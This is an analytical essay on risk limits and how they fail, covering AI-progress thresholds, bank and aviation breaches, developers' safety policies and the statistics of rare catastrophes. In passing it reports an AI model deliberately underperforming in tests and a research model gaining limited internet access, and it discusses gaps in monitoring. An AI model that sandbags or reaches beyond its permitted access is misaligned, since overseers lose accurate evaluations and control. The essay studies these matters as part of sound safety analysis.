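AI that automates AI research is a different problem because it could lead to many kinds of harm. It could make attacks easier, leave less time to build defences and make new models harder to understand. Anterola and colleagues found no way to model all these paths for an unprecedented development, so they propose a limit on the rate of progress instead. A company would cross this limit if AI progressed at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for three months or more.

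The numbers come from companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's to twice the usual rate, measured over a year. If "several months" means three, both add the same amount of extra progress:

(5 − 1) × ¼ year = (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year

The measure of progress is an index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, the score of the company's best model rose from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, well short of five times.

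The trend comes from a fixed period in the past, which avoids the imaginary airline's mistake of letting bad years loosen its alert levels. But a company could progress four times as fast as the trend for a whole year without crossing the limit. It would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as either company's threshold implies. A limit on accumulated extra progress would prevent this. Anterola and colleagues intend their rule as a minimum that all three leading companies could accept, and any company could adopt a stricter one.

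They also point out that the index measures how fast progress was before the newest model could help with research, so a company may cross the limit some time after the danger has begun. The index also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company might just have bought more chips. They argue that unusually fast progress calls for more caution whatever its cause, because defences have less time to adapt.

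### Factors that rise together

Experts estimate the chance of each step in an attack on the assumption that the attacker has completed the earlier ones, so multiplying the estimates is correct even when the steps depend on each other. Dependence between the larger factors, however, is a problem. For example, if ransomware becomes easier, more criminals will probably take it up.

Suppose the ransomware scenario has two equally likely futures. In one, five groups succeed 3.2 percent of the time, and in the other, 15 groups succeed 9.6 percent of the time. The averages are still ten groups and 6.4 percent, but the expected harm is $128 million, not the $102 million calculated from those averages. This error is small compared with the other uncertainties. The error can be much larger for safeguards against a catastrophe, as in the flooded generator example.

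Murray and colleagues concede that they don't measure this link, and suggest breaking the factors down further in future work. They expect the dominant common cause to be a model performing below its real ability in tests, either because the testers did a poor job or because the model deliberately held back. Every estimate that uses the model's scores would then be too low.

### Missing scenarios and rare disasters

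A fault tree can include a small extra probability, called a *leak*, for causes that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they haven't listed every path. They also chose their scenarios partly because similar attacks had happened before. Experts had suggested stranger possibilities, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. They reply that such attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

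That reply is reasonable for estimating next year's cybercrime but poor for catastrophic risk, where an unlikely new kind of attack could do more harm than all the familiar ones. If the listed paths to a disaster have a total probability of 1 in a million a year and the unlisted ones 1 in 10,000, even a perfect analysis of the listed paths would miss 99 percent of the risk.

Experts can also overlook rare disasters within a listed scenario. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average harm, and people find it hard to judge how much a very rare, very large event adds to an average. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion loss adds $1 billion to the average annual harm, ten times the ransomware baseline. Murray and colleagues recommend a separate model for such extremes.

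### Benchmarks that wear out

The method requires benchmarks that models can't yet complete. In the cyber study of December 2025, the best score on Cybench was about 60 percent. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues reported a best score of about 93 percent and excluded the benchmark as saturated. Once a model solves every task, its score can't rise any further, so a much more dangerous successor would get the same risk estimate. Their own limit has a similar weakness. It is set at the first success on a network easier than the one OpenAI's latest models now solve in every completed run, so it can't distinguish between today's leading models.

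A score can mislead even before that, because the experts assume that a model which solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones. On BountyBench, the best system in the cyber study solved five of 47 tasks, those ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To fit this result to the assumption, the team added up the ranks, which gave 113, and looked for the run of easiest tasks with nearly the same sum. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. The system had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones.

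Murray and colleagues plan to combine several benchmarks into one measure of underlying ability, which should make the results depend less on any single test. An index such as Epoch AI's can also include new benchmarks as old ones stop being useful. Both would help track ability, but experts would still have to judge what each new level of ability means for the world.

### Checking the answers against events

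Murray and colleagues recognise that agreement among experts proves little, since they can all be wrong in the same way. In a small test, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot a bad number in a familiar field, but it is hardly evidence that experts can do the same for future events without precedent.

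They also propose to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, and to compare their models with security firms' records. One of their models predicts a large increase in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security firms should be able to see that increase. If a model predicts ten times the damage and losses stay flat, the model needs correcting, but the cause of the mismatch may be hard to identify because AI, criminals and defenders all change at once.

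For biological attacks, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent cases sets an upper bound on the risk, but that bound is far too loose to test an estimate of a very small probability. Forecasters can instead predict earlier steps, such as how much faster novices complete harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help. Experts who predict these poorly should then have less influence on the estimates that nobody can check.

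## What happens when a limit is breached

A warning protects people only if someone acts on it. People had figures that pointed to the danger before two large risk-control failures at banks, an air crash and a midair collision, but the risky activity continued in all four cases. Official inquiries later traced who saw the figures and what they did in response.

### The intended sequence

At the imaginary bank, the corporate lending arm may lose at most €2 billion in a severe year. Suppose a large new loan raises its estimated loss from €1.9 billion to €2.1 billion. A sound procedure then has five steps:

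1. *Detection.* Overnight, software compares the estimate with the limit and flags the breach.
2. *Report.* The head of corporate lending, who owns the limit, gets the alert that morning.
3. *Escalation.* The chief risk officer gets the same alert at the same time, so the head of lending cannot delay it, and tells the board if the breach is serious.
4. *Action.* The lending arm makes no more large loans until the estimate is back below €2 billion.
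5. *Exception.* If the board would rather keep the loan, it signs a waiver that records the reason, the size of the excess and the date on which the waiver ends.

Banks escalate breaches through a structure called the three lines of defence. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) describes the first line as the business units that take risks and have to manage them, the second as an independent risk management function, and the third as internal audit. The first line escalates a breach to the second, whose staff should not lose a bonus if the bank turns down a loan.

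The waiver matters because some breaches are harmless, and if a bank forbids exceptions, staff will probably make them without recording them. Without the end date, a temporary waiver can become the new limit, because no one has to decide again whether to allow it.

The response to a breach can fail in four ways. Staff can change the measure so that the reading falls, or move the limit so that the same reading no longer exceeds it. They can also leave both unchanged and tolerate the breach. Finally, the breach can go unnoticed because nobody is responsible for the data.

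### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. In its 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012.

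One of the limits was on *value at risk*, an estimate of how much the office could lose on a bad day. In January the trades pushed both the office and the whole bank over their limits for four days. Detection, reporting and escalation all worked, and the news reached the bank's most senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit.

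At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their positions and later added to them. Work on the model had started in 2011, before the breach, but the office pressed for quick approval while it was over the limit.

JPMorgan's own review of the new model found that staff copied data between spreadsheets by hand and that one formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 percent of the average. Dividing by the sum gives 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 percent, so the market looks half as volatile as it is. The bank withdrew the model in May.

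Two other measures gave warning. The portfolio's sensitivity to changes in credit prices was double its limit in January and more than ten times the limit by mid-April. Risk staff considered the measure misleading, and the bank stopped using it. The second measure, a model, estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the final loss, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The OCC, the bank's regulator, received reports of the breaches but did not investigate.

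### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its inquiry, the bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay in the bank.

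A hypothetical example shows why this works on paper. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity, and its limit is a loss of 30 percent of its equity if interest rates rise by two percentage points. *Duration* is roughly the percentage by which something loses value when rates rise by one point. If the assets have a duration of five, they lose $10 billion when rates rise by two points. But low-interest deposits are worth more to a bank when rates are high, and their value increases with the length of time customers are expected to stay.

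| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Gain on deposits | Net loss | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.4 billion | 64% |
| 4 | $10 billion | $7.2 billion | $2.8 billion | 28% |

Under the second assumption, the bank is no longer in breach, even though it has sold no bonds. The Federal Reserve called the real bank's assumptions counterintuitive, and they were, because rising rates give customers a reason to move their money somewhere that pays more.

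During 2022 the bank also removed the hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, because it expected rates to fall again. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, its unrealised losses on bonds grew from about $1.6 billion to $17.7 billion over the year. Management removed the chief risk officer that year over doubts about the officer's experience. Executives' pay depended on short-term profits and was not tied to any measure of risk.

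From July 2022 the bank also repeatedly failed its own test of whether it would have enough cash under stress. Managers arranged more funding slowly and made the test's assumptions milder.

Supervisors knew about much of this. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* cites an internal report for the last quarter of 2021 that noted the bank's breach of its interest-rate limits. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners found weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they only gave advice until November 2022. Supervisors also spent more than seven months in 2022 and 2023 drafting an agreement that would have required improvements across the bank, but the bank closed before they delivered it. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

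### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, so the rule against catastrophic single failures did not stop the company from relying on one sensor.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. On December 3, its specialists estimated that the fleet would have up to 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing left the program unchanged, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft (2020). The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the new instructions in time. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. On March 10, 2019, a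 second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

The forecast of 15 crashes was far above the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The FAA planned for a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly 432 million hours in total. Fifteen crashes would then be about one every 29 million hours, or about 35 times the limit.

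The same forecast implied a much smaller risk over a few months. With only about 350 of the aircraft flying and one crash expected every 29 million hours, the chance of another in the next 14 weeks was about 1 in 100. An official could have thought that acceptable while Boeing finished its correction. But the forecast depended heavily on the assumption that 99 in 100 crews would cope. If only nine in ten had coped, and crashes had risen in proportion to the crews who failed, the forecast would have been 150 crashes and the 14-week risk about 1 in 10.

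A regulator that tolerates a breach for a short time is relying on the short-term estimate, so it should first test the assumption that matters most. In this case, that meant putting ordinary pilots in a simulator with a realistic set of conflicting alarms.

### Close encounters near Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River.

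In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told Congress that a helicopter flying over the eastern riverbank at the route's recommended maximum of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33. The gap was smaller if the helicopter flew further west. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, by the head of the board's safety data group, Price (2026), reported that 49 percent of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the altitude limits at least once. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

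There had been many warnings before the crash. Michigan Public (2025) reports 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft from October 2021 to December 2024, about one for every 62 commercial flights in or out of the airport. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. According to FlightGlobal, Homendy said soon after the crash that the FAA could have used the data at any time.

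Most of the people who could have acted never saw those figures. One FAA system calculated distances between aircraft automatically, but the programme that shares safety data with airlines did not monitor its results. Another system recorded helicopters flying above their maximum altitude, but the FAA had not used it to look for such flights. The airline had no access to either system. The army did not collect flight data from its helicopters, and the pilots in its brigade had filed no reports of near collisions.

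Between June 2022 and May 2025, which includes the four months after the crash, the FAA's software produced 874 reports of possible risks around the airport. Staff checked each one, mainly for compliance with the rules, and classed none as a near midair collision. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so counts from different systems were hard to compare, and no alert level would have meant the same thing in all of them.

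After a helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. Senior managers didn't adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled that the managers never explained why. The group also wanted to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules reserved the term "hotspot" for hazards on the ground.

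On the night of the crash, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, up to 12 aircraft at once, although there were enough staff to split the work. Supervisors had to log the time and reason whenever they combined the two positions, until the tower dropped that requirement in 2023. Homendy said the board thought supervisors became less likely to consider the risk once they no longer had to log the decision.

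The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to review its data or act on recommendations among the causes. It recommends that the FAA define close encounters objectively, keep a public database of them, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft have been in one. Telling operators could help a good deal, since one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its flights had been setting off collision warnings in airliners.

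### Checks for each kind of failure

A single case can involve several kinds of failure. JPMorgan's managers raised one limit, replaced one model and abandoned another measure within about four months.

| What went wrong | Where | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff changed the measure | JPMorgan's model, Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions | report the old and new figures side by side for six months |
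| Managers moved the limit | JPMorgan's temporary increase | give the board a dated list of every change to a limit |
| Managers or regulators tolerated the breach | Silicon Valley Bank from 2017, the 737 MAX | report how many days each breach has lasted |
| Nobody owned the data | Reagan airport | name one person to review each data source and one who can act on it |

A changed measure is the hardest of these for a board to notice, because the next report shows a reading inside the limit, while a tolerated breach stays visible. Silicon Valley Bank tolerated a breach that appeared in its reports for years, then changed the assumptions behind the measure, and the breach disappeared from the reports.

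### Thresholds at AI developers

AI developers set their own thresholds and can change them. METR compared 12 published safety policies in 2025 and found that nine included conditions for halting a model's release and eight included conditions for halting its development, according to Anterola and colleagues.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the cyber attack category from its policy. The category covered models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but the company had said that neither the exact threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. Anthropic still tests its models for these abilities, but Anterola and colleagues point out that its policy no longer commits it to respond to the results. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds and Google DeepMind has one.

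This is a milder case than JPMorgan's. The old text set no level, so no model could have breached it, and Anthropic still has cyber safeguards. But outsiders now have no written commitment to check those safeguards against. The timing was also poor, because two months later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its policy covers both observed and expected speed-ups, so it could rely on a forecast. Five days earlier METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

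An early warning is meant to let a company declare a threshold met on the basis of a forecast, and Anthropic deserves credit for not waiting for proof. It is less clear what the declaration changed. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. In the bank's five-step procedure, a statement about what the company "may" do belongs to the discussion before the action, whereas a required action would specify what stops and until when.

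On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. From September 20 to October 1, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Its leading models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must also pass one review before staff can use them and another before release.

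The September pause followed the intended order better than any of the four earlier cases, since OpenAI stopped the risky activity while it repaired the safeguard. The decision was still OpenAI's own, and OpenAI is the main source for what happened. Detection had been weaker than the response. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found that it did not cover reinforcement learning at all when they began testing. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

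The 35 seconds also cover only the last part of a response, after staff have noticed the problem and decided to stop. If staff take two days to notice that a model has reached the internet and six hours to agree on a halt, cutting the time to carry out the halt from an hour to 35 seconds shortens the whole response by less than 2 percent.

### Automatic triggers and discretion

An *automatic trigger* fixes the response in advance, so nobody has to choose one during the breach. The argument for this is that people make worse decisions then, because they have money or reputation at stake, the evidence is never complete, and waiting another week seems harmless. The Federal Reserve found that the supervisors it had assigned to Silicon Valley Bank were too deliberative and kept gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated.

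American banking law requires regulators to restrict a bank once its capital falls below set levels. But Silicon Valley Bank's capital rating was satisfactory until it failed in 2023, so these triggers never took effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended adding triggers based on measures other than capital, as JD Supra reported after that year's bank failures.

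One candidate for an automatic trigger is any breach of a bank's own limits that lasts longer than 90 days. This might well have flagged Silicon Valley Bank years earlier. But a regulator that punishes banks for breaking their own limits gives them a reason to set looser ones. AI developers have the same incentive, because a company that must stop training when it crosses a threshold will want that threshold to be high, vague or removed. Automatic triggers therefore work best when someone other than the risk-taker sets the threshold.

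False alarms are another difficulty. Air traffic controllers have a system that warns them of possible collisions, and Homendy cites an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of its alerts are a nuisance. If the figure is 85 percent, an automatic response is worthwhile only when responding to a true alert prevents harm at least 1 ÷ 0.15, or almost seven, times as great as the burden of each response. Looking at the radar screen easily meets that condition, but ordering an airliner to abandon its landing might not, because the manoeuvre adds work and some risk of its own in crowded airspace. The system's alerts are identical whether the conflict is minor or severe, and the NTSB wants the FAA to make the serious ones stand out.

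An alert level based on past data would not have helped at Reagan airport. The 85 closest encounters averaged about two a month, and that rate would not have triggered an alert set above the average. The level had to come from a judgement about how close is too close, regardless of how often such encounters usually happened.

An automatic rule still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide whether the trigger condition has occurred. Silicon Valley Bank broke a regulation when it failed its own cash stress test, and supervisors should have ordered it to act at once. But the bank and its supervisors both described the shortfall as "operational", and the supervisors issued no order.

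For catastrophic risks, a reasonable compromise is to make the first step automatic and leave the later ones to judgement. The first step should be quick and reversible, such as pausing a training run or closing a helicopter route while jets use the runway it passes. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the activity early, but only people outside the business should be able to restart it before the cause is known. Whoever wants to continue then has to justify doing so. However, a developer that pauses for a false alarm loses time to its rivals and may be tempted to make its detectors less sensitive.

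### When the limit itself is wrong

Some limits should be changed. The NRC's limit on large releases of radioactivity, for example, would have been far stricter than anyone intended. The staff gave their reasons for dropping it, and no plant was waiting for them to do so, because they had never managed to define a large release.

JPMorgan's traders also thought their measures were wrong. People who have just exceeded a limit often sincerely believe this, and they may be right. They should therefore be able to propose a change, but an independent reviewer should decide whether to approve it, and the required action should stay in force in the meantime. If the January model had been sound, running it beside the old one for a few weeks would have cost JPMorgan some trading profit. A reviewer who compared the two would also have had to ask why the measured risk had halved when the positions had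 not.

AI developers will have to revise their thresholds far more often than banks or nuclear regulators do, because models become too capable for the tests to measure, as happened with Cybench. A developer can replace an outdated test without weakening its commitments if it puts the new threshold into force before it removes the old one. Anthropic removed its cyber category before adding a replacement, and by July 2026 it still had no new cyber threshold.

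## How small a probability the evidence can support

An organisation that never changes its risk limit still has to show that it is within that limit. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the evidence usually starts with a count of zero, which proves less than people tend to think.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance p of going wrong, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

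(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. After 100 such operations, the death rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

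If researchers have worked with a family of viruses for 80 years without starting a pandemic, the bound is 3 ÷ 80, or almost 4 percent a year. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that. Testers would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show that aviation's limit of one per billion hours is met, which is about 340,000 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

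Other knowledge can lower the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer, which 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the rate of serious reactions. But the old agent caused them in only 0.15 percent of patients. If an analyst expects the new agent to be about as safe and starts out 95 percent sure that its rate is below 0.75 percent, the analyst's upper bound after the 167 patients is 0.11 percent, about one-sixteenth of the rule's. This lower bound depends on the assumption that the two agents are alike, and a technology without precedent has nothing similar to compare it with.

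A high bound meant to be conservative can also understate a danger. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. With the rule of three's bound as the test's false-alarm rate, her chance of having the disorder came out at about 2 percent. An estimate that used everything the doctors knew about the test put it at about 5 percent. The rule of three gave the lower figure because it set the false-alarm rate too high. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the full range of uncertainty instead of a worst case.

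### How aviation reaches one in a billion

Manufacturers calculate the aviation figure from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can test. In the earlier example of an aircraft with two control channels, each channel failed once in 100,000 hours, so the chance of losing both in the same hour was 1 in 10 billion. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support the figure for each channel, while testing the combined figure directly would take 30 billion hours.

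The shortcut assumes that failures are independent, which can be fair for parts that wear out if they have separate housings and power supplies. Software instead fails because of mistakes in its design, which every copy shares. Some engineers have therefore had separate teams write several versions of a program and chosen the output by a vote among the versions.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each of which gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If each version runs once a second and their errors are independent, two would be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, the chance of failure could be as high as 1 percent an hour.

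Testing cannot establish independence at these levels either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure roughly once in 10 billion hours. Even if the real rate were once in 10 million hours, testers would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years. Knight and Leveson tested less reliable programs, whose shared errors were common enough to count. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

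Other kinds of evidence also run out early, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For someone with no other information, the chance that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will survive another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

so 1,000 good hours give only an even chance of 1,000 more. A good development method helps less than one might hope. If it has met its target in ten projects out of ten, the same kind of reasoning leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will miss. Debugging has diminishing returns too. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all these kinds of evidence together could not support the most extreme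 requirements for complex software.

Yet airliners do seem to be this reliable. Downer writes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that accident rates imply more than a billion hours between failures of critical systems, although no test or model could have established this beforehand. He attributes this reliability to decades of learning from crashes and near misses, and to manufacturers who kept new aircraft close to old ones, often giving up promising innovations. On this account, one in a billion describes the service record of a family of similar designs, and the figure applies to a new design only to the extent that it resembles them. The 737 MAX belonged to a family with a long record, but new software that relied on one sensor was enough to make that record misleading.

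The critics and the aviation industry disagree less about whether aircraft are safe than about how far to trust a safety calculation made before an aircraft enters service. An avionics standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability, because their results did not deserve confidence. Regulators ask for rigorous procedures instead. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still objected to demanding a tiny probability of failure and then certifying systems by a method that cannot demonstrate it. They would prefer regulators to openly accept a looser requirement, at least early in a system's life.

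They also denied setting any fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on how small a probability evidence can support. A short program that shuts down a reactor is easier to test than an air traffic control network. Faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, but then the main doubt is whether the simulation is right.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

For some hazards there is no service record, and experts calculate the risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

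P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and puts the chance of catastrophe if it does at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives 1 in a million, so the total risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's own calculation more precise would barely change that total.

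A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. One statistical study estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may be more careful, but they make mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

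Engineers face the same difficulty. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that a reliability claim is rarely certain. If an engineer is 99.9 percent confident that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance that it fails more often, possibly much more often.

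One objection to Ord and colleagues is that a flaw in the report could just as well mean that the risk is lower than it says. But when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly every other value is higher. Another objection is that their own argument might be wrong. They reply that even if it has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the best estimate in the example is still about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure. They also reject the charge that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one.

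### Colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, often at higher energies, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. One analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent.

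Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument from Earth's survival after the collider had been running for five years. If planets were often destroyed in this way, only the inhabitants of surviving planets would be around to consider the question, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and got an upper bound of 1 in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues treat this episode as evidence that experts miss flaws. It also mildly supports the physicists' conclusion, because repairing the flaw revealed no danger. The important question is how often a flawed safety argument hides a real hazard, and one case provides very little evidence about that.

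With the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, the worry was black holes. Giddings and Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each a backup for the one before:

- Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
- If they didn't, those from a collider could be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes lost their electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests they could not do.
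- If they were stable and neutral after all, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime, or have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. The arguments rely on some of the same physics, so the real chance is probably higher.

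Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not find it conclusive. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

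Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". They published no probability, though *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the number adds nothing to the safety case. The argument from old stars is much stronger, because it relies on observation and holds even if black holes do not evaporate. Ord and colleagues show that the safety case could not justify an extremely small probability, but they do not show that the LHC was dangerous. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning limits what we can infer from this, because nobody would have survived a catastrophe to report it.

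### Two estimates for engineered influenza

Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam studies how altered H5N1 bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) called for a halt to research that aims to create such viruses. As *Gain-of-Function Research* recounts, they put the chance of starting a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 percent for each year a laboratory does the work, and estimated that such a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. Fouchier used the same data and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

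Two inputs contribute about equally to the gap. Fouchier's second figure below is inferred from his other two, assuming his final estimate is for the whole laboratory.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection per year | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | 5% to 60% | about 1 in 33,000 | 1,700 to 20,000 |
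| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33 billion | 3 million to over 30 million |

The higher infection rate comes from American accident records. From 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories reported 639 releases of dangerous agents and 11 infections, none of which spread further. In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) lowered the rate because staff in his laboratory handle animals in pairs, run experiments in closed cabinets, wear masks and are vaccinated against H5N1. For the second input, he assumed that an infected worker would also be taking antiviral drugs in quarantine.

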